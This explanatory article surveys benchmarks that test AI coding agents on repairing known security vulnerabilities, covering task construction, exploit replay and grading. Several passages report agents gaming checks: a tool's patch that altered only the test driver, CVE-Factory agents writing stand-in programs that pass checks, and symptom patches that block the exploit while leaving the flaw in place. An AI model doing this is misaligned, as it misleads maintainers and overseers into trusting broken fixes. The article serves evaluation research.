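# Testing AI coding agents on repairing real security vulnerabilities: removing the exploit and preserving behaviour

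## What does it mean to test an agent on repairing a known vulnerability?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do harm, such as reading other people's data or crashing the machine. Programmers repair it by changing the source code, and the file that records the change is called a patch. AI coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, can also write patches. Researchers test these agents on vulnerabilities that real open-source projects have already repaired. The agent receives the code from before the repair and must write its own repair, which automatic checks then grade.

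The measured success rate depends on what the testers check. A patch can stop the one attack they try but leave the flaw in place, or it can close the flaw but break the software. If the testers don't check for either problem, they will count both patches as repairs.

The vulnerability is "known" in the sense that somebody else has found it, so the agent's work begins after the discovery. The project's developers have also released a patch of their own, the official fix, which gives the testers something to compare with. (It may also have ended up in the model's training data, which is a problem for these tests.)

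### One task from start to finish

A researcher who finds a flaw in an open-source project usually tells its maintainers in private. The maintainers write and release a fix, then publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and what an attacker could do with it. The flaw usually also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of mistake, so many products can share one CWE number. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, writing passwords directly into source code.

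CVE-2026-40864 is a flaw in JupyterHub, a server that gives groups of people access to programming notebooks. The flaw is in the server's protection against forged requests, which a malicious website sends through the browser of a logged-in user. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, the engineer giovannigatti (2026) made repairing it one of 20 tasks in CVE-Bench, a small benchmark drawn entirely from Python projects.

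To set up a task, the tester finds the official fix in the project's version history and restores the code to its state before that change. The tester then puts this code in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and everything it needs to run. Every agent therefore starts from the same point, and its mistakes stay inside the container.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs the task and collects the patch. A test score therefore always measures the model and the harness together. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe the usual harness, which offers a command line, file editing and sometimes web browsing, and runs until the agent either signals that it has finished or uses up its budget. The CVE-Bench harness let agents list, read,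 search, edit, create and delete files and run the project's tests, for at most 20 turns. It gave them no command line, because agents that have one can search for the official fix instead of working out their own.

The agent also needs to know what is wrong. It may get the full advisory or a much less detailed description. Some benchmarks also provide a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC), an input or small program that shows the vulnerability can be triggered. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* notes that defenders, not just attackers, use exploits, as proof of a vulnerability.

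For C and C++ programs, where many flaws involve reading or writing the wrong part of memory, the agent may also receive a report from a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory and reports where that happened. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, for example, typically makes a program run at half speed and ends it at the first error it detects. Graders can also use the sanitizer, by running the PoC against the patched program and checking whether the sanitizer still stops it. The report shows where the program failed, but the mistake that caused the failure may be elsewhere in the code. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, found agents patching the code where the crash occurred even when the developers had made their repair elsewhere.

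After the agent stops, the CVE-Bench harness adds a security test that the agent has not seen, which fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the official fix. The harness also runs the project's existing tests, called regression tests, to check whether the patch broke anything they cover. In one run on the JupyterHub flaw, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini was told what an attacker could do but not which file was at fault. It found the right file and identified that the code exempted too many requests from the protection, but it tightened the wrong exemption. The patch passed every regression test and failed the security test. If giovannigatti had run only the regression tests, the patch would have looked like a repair.

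The tests used for grading can also reject valid fixes. Five of the hidden tests in CVE-Bench initially did so when a fix differed from the official one. After giovannigatti corrected those tests, the models' success rates rose by three to seven percentage points.

Le and colleagues grade each patch in four phases. They build the patched program, run each PoC ten times (some flaws appear only occasionally), run the regression tests, and then run the developer's test, which the project's developers wrote together with the official fix. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes all four phases. An attempt is one complete try at a patch. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this a trial in its guidance on testing agents and recommends running several per task because a model's output varies between runs.

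### Four ways a patch can turn out

Two questions decide what a patch is worth: whether the exploit still works, and whether the software still does what it should. Suppose that a website lets its users upload files into a folder, and that by choosing an unusual file name a user can make the server save the file somewhere else. An agent could return any of these patches:

| | Intended behaviour preserved | Intended behaviour broken |
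|---|---|---|
| **Exploit removed** | Repaired: the server checks where each file would end up and refuses any place outside the folder. Ordinary uploads work as before. | Disabled: the server refuses every upload. The exploit fails, and so does everything else. |
| **Exploit still works** | Left open: the patch adds a line to the server's log and changes nothing else. | Broken and still open: the server now refuses all file names with accented letters, while the attacker's file name still gets through. |

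Only the first cell holds a behaviour-preserving fix, a patch that removes the vulnerability and leaves the software's intended behaviour unchanged. But a benchmark can sort patches only by what its tests detect, so other patches can end up in that cell by mistake. For example, an agent might make the server refuse only the exact file name in the PoC. The PoC then fails and ordinary uploads work, but a slightly different name still puts a file outside the folder. This is a symptom patch, which blocks the known exploit or crash but leaves the cause in place. Le and colleagues mention treating the PoC input as a special case as one way to pass the checks without a proper repair. Another is to switch off the feature that contains the flaw. Such patches can score the same on a leaderboard as a fix that the maintainers would have accepted.

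There are also examples of the other cells in practice. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repair tools, language models and agents on 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects. Of 119 patches that stopped the exploit, 15 made the project's own tests fail, which puts them in the same cell as the disabled upload function. Bui and colleagues suspect that brittle tests caused some of these failures, so perhaps not all 15 belong there. The "left open" cell includes runs in which the agent changed nothing. In CVE-Bench, gpt-5.5 opened the right file for one login flaw on its third turn, and the repair needed two lines. The model then looked for the problem in other files until its turns ran out, and never made an edit.

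The table doesn't show whether a patch introduces a new vulnerability. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, writes that a fix should remove the vulnerability completely, leave the system's functions alone, and introduce no new vulnerability. A patch could belong in the table's first cell and still create a vulnerability elsewhere. None of the four phases that Le and colleagues use is designed to look for new vulnerabilities.

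### Why the two goals pull apart

Each goal is trivial to reach if the other doesn't count. Delete the upload function and no exploit against it can work. Return an empty patch and all existing behaviour survives, the vulnerability included. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, make the point with a file server that lets attackers read files outside the shared folder. A defender cannot simply disable downloads, since downloads are what the server is for. They write the grade as a product:

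$$R = S \cdot F$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if the tests of the existing functions still pass and 0 otherwise. The patch that deletes the function scores $1 \cdot 0 = 0$, and the empty patch scores $0 \cdot 1 = 0$. CWE-bench, which is a different benchmark from CVE-Bench, plants its own flaws in real projects without describing them to the agent, so it tests finding and repairing together. The scoring rule works equally well for disclosed vulnerabilities.

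Most real patches lie between these extremes, where the conflict is harder to see. A repair often has to make the program refuse something it used to accept, and it must block variants of the attack without turning away legitimate users. A grader therefore needs both harmful inputs that should fail and harmless ones that should work. The harmless inputs most worth trying are those that resemble the attack. An old regression test may contain none of these, because whoever wrote it hadn't thought about the flaw.

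Success is easier to verify when testing an agent's ability to attack, because a working exploit is its own proof, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues observe. A repair has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried yet, and no finite set of tests can establish that.

Le and colleagues go further and call a fix that stops the PoC but breaks a small part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. This seems right for symptom patches, since people stop looking at a flaw once they believe it is fixed. It is less convincing for a patch that openly disables a feature. An administrator whose site is under attack may well prefer to disable uploads for a week rather than leave the site vulnerable. However, that is an emergency measure, and these benchmarks are meant to test repair.

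### Why patching has become the bottleneck

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic itself turned the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. People often sum up the result as 1,596 vulnerabilities found and 97 patched; giovannigatti does so too, and gives the gap as the reason for building CVE-Bench. The number found was much larger. According to the wording of Anthropic's dashboard on 22 May, preserved in a message on the site of the security project Openwall (2026), 1,596 is the number that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, puts the model's own count of candidates at 23,019. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard:

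| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities with a patch has doubled, from 6% to 12%, but is still small. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share. Maintainers had had little time, since the usual period before public disclosure is 90 days. Anthropic was probably missing some patches that projects had released without an advisory. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

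The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches belonged to the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, 967 of those vulnerabilities would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The real backlog may be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The November dashboard partly answers this objection, although most of the findings are still not public. It lists public CVE records and advisories, and it publishes digital fingerprints of findings whose details are still secret, so that outsiders can check the details against them later.

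Writing the patch is only part of repairing a vulnerability. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, distinguishes four stages: scanning for vulnerabilities, sorting and analysing the reports, developing and releasing fixes, and getting users to install them. Many projects were already stuck at the second stage. Companies repair their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning and patching tool to business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source fixes usually having to wait for volunteers. An agent that writes patches could save those volunteers time at the third stage, but only if they can trust its patches without checking each one closely by hand.

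## How is a benchmark built from disclosed vulnerabilities?

Testers need past vulnerabilities for which they already know what a repair should achieve, so that they can judge whether maintainers could trust an agent's patches. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of CVEs, gained 40,009 entries in 2024. But a tester has to find the old code, get it running again and trigger the flaw, which isn't possible for most entries. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 38,201 vulnerability records and produced 200 tasks.

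### From a public record to a working case

Le and colleagues built a dataset of 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects, using a procedure that contains all the usual steps. They drew the bugs from GitHub issues (public bug reports), GitHub security advisories, the RustSec database of advisories for the Rust language, and the projects' version histories. Most other teams begin with a central catalogue, such as the NVD or the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database, and some begin with fuzzing reports. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of distorted inputs and keeps the ones that crash it, so each report comes with a PoC. Shen and colleagues started from ARVO, a collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities that supplies the crashing input, the official fix and a program that still runs.

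Next, the tester identifies two points in the project's version history: the commit (a recorded set of changes) that contains the official fix, and a vulnerable version from before it. Bui and colleagues discarded every advisory that they could not trace to exactly one fix commit. The vulnerable version is usually the fix's parent, the state of the code immediately before the fix. *CVE-Bench* by Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025), a different benchmark from giovannigatti's, and *VulnRepairEval* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) both used the parent. In SEC-bench, some of the vulnerable versions first chosen were so far from the fix that the official patch no longer applied. Lee and colleagues corrected 17 problem cases by searching backwards from the fix until they found a version where the PoC crashed the program and the official patch both applied and stopped the crash.

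The old code then has to run on a modern machine, which usually means recreating its original software environment. Thirty of the 100 tasks in Vul4Py need a version of Python older than 3.11 because the project's dependencies won't install on 3.11. Lee and colleagues cite research in which even bugs with detailed instructions failed to reappear more than half the time unless the compiler settings, library versions and operating system all matched. Once somebody has found the right combination, a container preserves it for every later run.

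Triggering the flaw again is where many cases drop out. In SEC-bench, AI agents do this work: one builds the program, the next gets a PoC to work, and the last prepares the fix. Each starts only if the previous one succeeded, so their success rates multiply:

$$0.817 \times 0.394 \times 0.692 \approx 0.22$$

That is how 898 candidates became 200 tasks, and the PoC stage lost the most.

Getting a working proof of concept (PoC) is much easier when somebody has already published an exploit. Wei and colleagues allowed up to two hours for each of 1,000 CVEs. They found public PoCs for 442 and got 192 of those (43%) to work. They had to write their own PoCs for the other 558 and succeeded for 38 (7%). Published exploits are rare, however. Lee and colleagues cite 4.2% as the share of CVEs that have public exploit code within a year.

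Le and colleagues wrote many of their own exploits as well, including 37 of the 62 for the Go language:

| Language | Projects | Cases | Where the exploits came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 10 | 25 | Mostly input files attached to the bug report; five are small C programs |
| Go | 51 | 62 | Small Go programs: 25 from the bug report or advisory, 37 written by Le and colleagues |
| Rust | 23 | 25 | Small Rust programs: from the RustSec advisory where it had one, otherwise adapted from the bug report or written by Le and colleagues |

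For each case they made a folder that holds everything a test run needs:

- scripts that build the program, run the PoC and run the regression tests
- the PoC
- the official fix, which the agent never sees
- the developer's test, which is also hidden from the agent by default
- the description of the bug
- a configuration file that records the exact version of each component

A repaired program will often reject a malicious file and exit with an error message, which is correct behaviour. The script that runs the PoC therefore reports a failure only if the program crashes in the way the vulnerability causes.

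The description usually comes from an existing bug report, advisory, sanitizer report, or some combination of these. It needs checking because these texts sometimes reveal the fix. Developers often discuss possible patches under a bug report, so Lee and colleagues read all their reports and removed the patches. One CVE description that Wang and colleagues print as an example of their CVE-Bench tasks identifies the commit that repaired the flaw.

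Le and colleagues included a case in their dataset only if it met three conditions. The project had to build and run its tests in under half an hour. The official fix had to add a test or meaningfully change one. With that fix applied, the program had to build, withstand the PoC, and pass both the regression tests and the developer's test. Le and colleagues repaired or discarded cases that failed the third condition.

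The last condition concerns only the fixed version. Most teams also require the exploit to work on the vulnerable version, which is just as important because a PoC that never worked would also fail on the fixed version. Le and colleagues reproduced the crash for the C/C++ cases because they needed the sanitizer report. The validation they describe for Go and Rust has no such step, although they wrote the PoCs for these languages by hand. Their list of cases also gives the same commit as both the vulnerable and the fixed version of one Go project, the web framework Fiber. This is probably only an error in the list, but an automatic check of both versions would have ruled out an error in the benchmark itself.

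The 112 cases are not all independent. Two of the five from libxml2, a library for reading XML files, have the same vulnerable commit and fix. All 25 C/C++ cases are listed by bug report or commit rather than by CVE number or advisory, so some may be crashes that nobody formally classed as vulnerabilities.

### What selection does to the sample

Each admission condition excludes some kinds of vulnerability more than others. The half-hour limit favours small and medium-sized programs. Web browsers can take hours to compile, so they would not qualify, although their flaws are among the most serious. Le and colleagues say they probably have too many well-maintained projects and too many easily reproduced bugs.

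Requiring each fix to come with a test has a similar effect. A developer who adds a test along with a security fix is probably careful in other ways too, and the code around the flaw may be easier to understand and repair. giovannigatti had planned to grade patches with the maintainers' own tests, but found that many fixes came without any. He then had a Claude Sonnet model write tests from the advisory, the old code and the fix, and ran each test on both versions of the program. This kept more vulnerabilities in the benchmark. Running a test on both versions shows whether it detects the flaw, but not whether it rejects other correct fixes, because a test that accepts only the official fix still passes this check. The five overly strict tests in his CVE-Bench went unnoticed for this reason.

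The sanitizer requirement probably changes the sample most. Lee and colleagues had 4,836 sufficiently documented records and kept the 898 with a sanitizer report. A sanitizer detects only misuse of memory, so it would miss a flaw that lets one customer of a website see another's invoices. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared repair benchmarks with the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main security risks in web applications, and found that PatchBench covers one of the ten categories. The comparison is slightly unfair to a benchmark of C and C++ programs, since few of these are web applications, but a good score on such a benchmark is still little evidence that an agent can repair flaws in login systems or access rights.

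A benchmark can also draw most of its tasks from a few projects. SEC-bench covers 29 projects, but 115 of its 200 tasks come from four: the multimedia toolkit GPAC (43), the image processor ImageMagick (31), the programming language mruby (21) and LibreDWG, a library for technical drawings (20). An agent that happened to be good at GPAC's code would have an advantage on more than a fifth of the tasks.

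Some teams narrow the field further on purpose:

- Wang and colleagues took only projects with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub for their CVE-Bench, so all of them are popular.
- Wei and colleagues kept a type of weakness only if it had more than 100 CVEs and could occur in Python, JavaScript and Go alike.
- giovannigatti left out fixes that needed large changes to a program's interfaces, as well as any that touched compiled languages alongside Python. By his own account, this tilted the set towards compact repairs.

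Most of these choices probably make the tasks easier than repairing the average vulnerability, but selection can also make them harder. Shen and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities that the developers had repaired outside the functions named in the crash report, to test whether agents could trace a crash to its cause. They then moved the flaws into newer code so that agents couldn't repeat the old fix from memory.

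So a success rate of 50% does not mean that an agent could repair half of all disclosed vulnerabilities, and 60% on one benchmark may be a worse result than 50% on another. Comparisons within a single dataset are much safer because every agent faces the same selection of vulnerabilities. Le and colleagues likewise claim only that the differences between their test conditions are informative, not that their absolute rates hold for other bugs.

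### Why the official fix needs cleaning

A commit that fixes a vulnerability may also rename variables, update the documentation or add a feature. Researchers call these tangled commits. They cause problems because benchmarks use the official fix for much more than checking that the exploit fails.

Some benchmarks score a patch by its similarity to the official fix, or ask a language model whether the two are equivalent. A patch that repairs only the flaw will look incomplete if the official commit also contains many unrelated edits. Other benchmarks use the fix to show a model where to look. In Vul4Py, the models that worked without tools received the line ranges the developers had changed, so any unrelated edit in the commit would point them to irrelevant code. PatchBench runs harmless inputs through the agent's version of the program and a version with a reference patch, and requires both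 to give the same output. Shen and colleagues derived the reference patch by hand from the official fix. If they had left in an unrelated change, such as one to how the program rounds numbers, a correct patch would fail.

For PatchEval, four security researchers manually compared each of the 1,000 official fixes with its CVE description and weakness type, and kept only the lines needed to remove the vulnerability. Eight senior experts then reviewed the patches and revised 103 of them. Some had been incorrectly separated from unrelated changes, and others were poor fixes from the start, such as those that only marked a function as obsolete. Since about one patch in ten still needed revision after specialists had cleaned it, the uncleaned fixes in other datasets are likely to contain many more errors.

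Tests need the same attention, because a commit may add five tests, only one of which concerns the vulnerability. Bui and colleagues accepted a test only if it checked the security behaviour, ran the code that the fix had changed, and matched the flaw described in the advisory.

Cleaning up an official patch doesn't help if the patch fails to fix the flaw. Wang and colleagues' paper on VulnRepairEval describes cases in which the developers' first repair was incomplete, such as a flaw in PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, that needed a second CVE. Shen and colleagues checked every task for this problem, discarded those in which the official patch missed the cause of the flaw, and removed unrelated changes from the rest. In SEC-bench, the fixing agent writes a patch when it can't find a usable official one. The standard of comparison for those tasks is therefore partly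 an AI's work, although Lee and colleagues inspected these patches by hand and compared them with the official ones.

### Building tasks automatically

All this takes time. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, quote experts who spend between 5 and 24 hours reproducing a single CVE. Their own system does it in 48 minutes on average and can work on many CVEs at once. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in six stages, with a separate agent for each:

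1. An agent reads the CVE record and the pages it links to, and writes notes for the others. It gives up here if the software is proprietary or the source code is gone.
2. Another writes the task description, a reference fix, and two sets of tests, one for the vulnerability and one for the program's normal functions.
3. A third builds the container without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it can't tailor the program to them.
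4. The vulnerability tests must now fail and the function tests must pass. If they don't, an agent looks for the fault.
5. With the reference fix applied, both sets must pass.
6. A last agent goes over the whole package and looks for faked components and for places where the answer has leaked.

Scripts check whether the tests gave the required results, so an agent can't declare its own success. Splitting the work into stages also matters. When Luo and colleagues gave the entire job to a single Claude Code session, it completed none of the 31 CVEs they tried, while the six-stage system completed 28.

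In one of two checks on the output, Luo and colleagues had CVE-Factory rebuild 215 PatchEval tasks that experts had made by hand, then swapped parts between the two versions. In the experts' containers, 95% of the automatically written fixes passed the experts' tests. In CVE-Factory's containers, 96% of the experts' fixes passed CVE-Factory's tests, excluding cases in which Luo and colleagues judged their own tests to be stricter. Only 55% of the new tests gave the expected result when run on the experts' unrepaired programs. Luo and colleagues explain most of these failures by saying that their tests demand more, for instance that a whole website runs and not just one module. An AI agent rated 74% of the new tests as equal to the experts' or better. These results are good evidence for the fixes and containers, but weaker evidence for the tests.

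In a second, harder check, CVE-Factory attempted 554 vulnerabilities published between May and December 2025 and reported success on 499. Luo and colleagues then examined the 499 by hand. The vulnerable program had to come from an official source, the test had to carry out a real attack, and the fix had to repair the code, not just install a newer version. They judged 187 of the 499 to be failures by these standards.

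The most common fault, found in 94 cases, was that the agents had written a small stand-in for the vulnerable program because they could not get the real one or found it too complicated to install. The real source code was unavailable in only 42 of these cases. A stand-in passes every automatic check because it fails the security test before the "fix" and passes it afterwards. The agent in the last stage was supposed to catch such cases, but it sometimes accepted the earlier agents' justifications for them. Luo and colleagues later tried a separate AI judge, whose first version also accepted these justifications. After they instructed it to ignore them, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on all 500 CVEs in their comparison.

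That leaves 312 sound tasks from 554 attempts, or 56%. Luo and colleagues report 66.2%, which they describe as the rate without the cases that nobody could have reproduced. Their figure matches 312 out of 471, a total that excludes 42 inaccessible programs, 6 attempts that failed for outside reasons such as network faults, and 35 that failed because of limitations in CVE-Factory's own scripts. Those 35 should count as failures, so 56% is the better guide to what the system delivers, and someone still has to sort the good tasks from the bad.

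They assembled LiveCVEBench from the tasks that survived. It has 190 tasks from 153 repositories, and they intend to keep adding new CVEs. It covers much that the usual selection leaves out. PHP was the most common language in their sample, largely because of flaws in plugins for the website software WordPress, yet PatchEval, SEC-bench and Vul4Py contain no PHP. More than a quarter of the LiveCVEBench tasks need several containers running together, such as a website and its database, whereas every PatchEval task fits in one.

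### The main benchmarks

The table lists the main benchmarks by date. It also includes a dataset that Le and colleagues built to study testing methods rather than to rank models, and AutoPatchBench, which Shen and colleagues describe in their comparison of earlier work. A dash marks a missing repository count.

| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Source of the vulnerabilities | Checks on a patch |
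|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, Wang and colleagues | April 2025 | 509 | 120 | Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP | CVEfixes, a database of CVEs and their fixes | Tests that the authors wrote from each exploit |
| AutoPatchBench | 2025 | 136 | 46 | C, C++ | Fuzzing reports | PoC, further inputs from fuzzing, comparison of the program's internal state |
| SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues | June 2025 | 200 | 29 | C, C++ | OSV database | PoC with a sanitizer |
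| VulnRepairEval, Wang and colleagues | Sept. 2025 | 23 | – | Python | CVE records | PoC |
| PatchEval, Wei and colleagues | Nov. 2025 | 1,000, of which 230 can run | – | Python, JavaScript, Go | NVD | PoC and existing tests for the 230; similarity to the official fix |
| LiveCVEBench, Luo and colleagues | 2026 | 190 | 153 | 14 languages | CVE records | Generated security and function tests |
| CVE-Bench, giovannigatti | May 2026 | 20 | 18 | Python | GitHub advisories | Generated security tests, regression tests |
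| Vul4Py, Bui and colleagues | Aug. 2026 | 100 | 60 | Python | OSV database | Developer's test, regression tests |
| PatchBench, Shen and colleagues | Sept. 2026 | 213 | 32 | C, C++ | ARVO fuzzing reports, moved into newer code | PoC and variants, harmless inputs, regression tests |
| Dataset of Le and colleagues | Oct. 2026 | 112 | 84 | C, C++, Go, Rust | Bug reports, advisories, version histories | PoC, regression tests, developer's test |
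| CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Nov. 2026 | 250 | – | Eight languages | New flaws planted in real projects | Exploits and function tests that the authors wrote |

Some of these sizes need qualification. SEC-bench has grown, and Shen and colleagues used a version with 300 tasks. VulnRepairEval is small because it required published exploits that run. Its selection process started with 448 CVEs and followed 2,493 links. A language model sorted the linked pages, which left 109 CVEs with a complete exploit, and 23 of these were chosen. Label accuracy is a problem for CVE-Bench by Wang and colleagues, because its tasks come from the CVEfixes database, and Lee and colleagues cite a finding that only 51% of that database's labels are accurate.

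At least three unrelated benchmarks are named CVE-Bench, and only the two in the table measure repair. The third, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), consists of 40 tasks in which an agent must exploit a severe vulnerability in a web application. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the first version of that benchmark, while the best repair rate in the paper by Wang and colleagues was about 21%, with the much older GPT-4. The difference between these scores is not evidence of progress in repairing software, because the higher one measures exploitation.

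## How do benchmarks check that the exploit no longer works?

Benchmarks usually replay the supplied exploit, which must work on the vulnerable program and fail on the patched one. This is quick, needs no human judgement and catches patches that do nothing. But an exploit can fail for reasons unrelated to a repair, and one exploit covers only one of the ways to reach a flaw.

### Replaying the exploit

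Testers first have to decide what counts as the exploit failing. For a memory flaw, they can rely on a sanitizer to report the error. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) points out that other flaws often produce no such report. The test then has to look for the harm itself, such as a file saved in the wrong folder. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) accepts an exploit only if it enters the program the way real input would and detects the harmful effect itself.

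Some flaws appear only sometimes, for example when two parts of a program happen to use the same memory at the same moment. One failed replay then means little. If an exploit works with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all miss an unrepaired flaw is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times, which is enough to catch a moderately unreliable exploit but too few to reliably catch a rare failure. A flaw that appears in half of all runs would go undetected about once in a thousand cases, but one that appears in a tenth of runs would go undetected 35% of the time.

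An exploit can also fail because of a missing library or a network fault, even if the patch doesn't work. In VulnRepairEval, a September 2025 benchmark of 23 Python CVEs, Wang and colleagues guard against this by running the same exploit in two containers that differ only in the patch. The exploit must succeed in the unpatched container and fail in the patched one. A fault in the environment would make it fail in both, so the patch would get no credit.

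Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on VulnRepairEval, though the scores are now out of date. The models received the vulnerable files and had to find the flaw and write the patch without running anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repairing 5 of 23 vulnerabilities, while four models repaired none and the average was about 7%. Most failures had little to do with the exploit test, because the models either never found the flaw or wrote patches too malformed to apply.

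Wang and colleagues call the failure of the exploit "necessary, not sufficient". When they ran DeepSeek V3 as an agent, its repairs rose from 3 to 6, more than any model had managed alone. But they noticed that it tended to filter the program's input, which blocked the exploits without always removing the cause. The best score in the paper may therefore include patches that treat only the symptom.

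Comparing two containers also leaves a gap, because a patch that breaks the program makes the exploit fail only in the patched container, just as a real repair would. Wu and colleagues use a related test, in which they remove the patch and require the exploit to work again. This rules out a test environment that broke between runs. They write that it keeps a broken build from passing as a fix, but a patch that breaks the build would still pass, because the exploit fails with the patch and works without it.

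Catching such a patch takes a separate check that the program still builds and runs, like the build phase that Le and colleagues put first. Iranmanesh and colleagues build the distinction into the result and record one of three outcomes:

- **Reproduced:** the exploit ran and had its harmful effect.
- **Blocked:** the exploit ran and the effect did not occur.
- **Inconclusive:** the program didn't build, the run timed out, or part of the test was missing.

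Only "blocked" counts in the patch's favour.

The test files need protection too, since an agent that can edit a test can disable it. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou et al., 2026) shows a patch that an existing repair tool wrote for a flaw in a video decoder. The patch changed only the small driver program that feeds test inputs to the decoder, so the PoC no longer caused a crash, but the decoder was as vulnerable as before. Iranmanesh and colleagues prevent one form of tampering by copying the exploit files before the patching agent starts and undoing any changes the agent makes to them.

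### Why one blocked exploit proves little

*PoCo* (2025), a paper on exploits for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), points out that a correct patch must block every path to the flaw, not only the one that an exploit uses. It adds that a patch can stop an exploit by coincidence. For example, if an attack takes two steps and the PoC performs only the first, a patch that removes that step will stop the PoC even though the PoC never reached the flaw.

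Shen and colleagues work through CVE-2022-1276, a real vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments one by one, but packs 15 or more into an array and passes only the array.

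Certain assignments add two extra arguments, so for these the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. It set this limit correctly in one place but compared against 14 in another, so it left exactly 13 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, treated them as packed, and used an ordinary value as the array's address. It then read memory out of bounds, and the sanitizer stopped the program.

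The sanitizer report points to the virtual machine, although the mistake is in the compiler. The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The agent instead added a guard at the crash point to check whether the value is an array. With this guard, the PoC no longer causes a crash, so the patch passes.

The flaw is still there, however. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way and have no guard, so a similar assignment to an array can still read the wrong memory. The guard also lets a bad call through if the first argument is an array. The virtual machine then mistakes that array's contents for the whole argument list, and the program computes with the wrong values without crashing.

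A guard at the crash point can be the right fix, such as when a function crashes because it doesn't check a length. The mruby guard, however, is a symptom patch because the compiler still produces the faulty instructions, which can do damage elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues measured how often agents patch near the crash by checking whether their patches changed a function on the crash trace, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 300 tasks of SEC-bench, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the trace. That alone isn't suspicious, because the developers' own fixes did the same in 208 of the 300 tasks (69%). But in the other 92 tasks, where the official fix was elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the trace and passed the replay.

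Some of those patches may be sound, because a patch's location doesn't determine whether it is correct. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in libxml2 that two agents patched at the same line. The program could move a position marker to before the start of its data. One agent limited how far back the marker could move, so that it could never pass the start. The other, Codex with GPT-5.2, added checks that took effect only once the program had registered the end of its input, so the marker could still move too far back before then. SEC-bench can't tell such patches apart, because replay is its only check. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the benchmark's tasks under that check.

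Agents can trace a crash back to its source. In another mruby flaw, the compiler set the destination of a jump and then replaced an instruction with a longer one. This shifted the code, so the virtual machine landed in the middle of an instruction. Codex wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, found the shift and repaired the compiler. Kumushi, a system that Wang, Basque and colleagues built specifically to find root causes, put a guard at the crash point. It ranks suspicious functions by their links to the crash, and here no link led back to the compiler. Both patches passed every automatic check, even though Kumushi's left the compiler unrepaired.

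### Trying related exploits

Testers can make the replay harder to pass by using many inputs that trigger the same flaw. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues generate these inputs with two fuzzers, each run for ten minutes. One starts from the original PoC and follows its path through the program before branching off. The other explores the program more widely. Shen and colleagues keep the inputs that crash the vulnerable version but not the version with the reference patch. A patch fails if any of these inputs still sets off the sanitizer.

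Starting from the PoC produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 from the wider search. Testing with the additional inputs lowered the share of tasks passed by the best agent on PatchBench from 97% to 82%.

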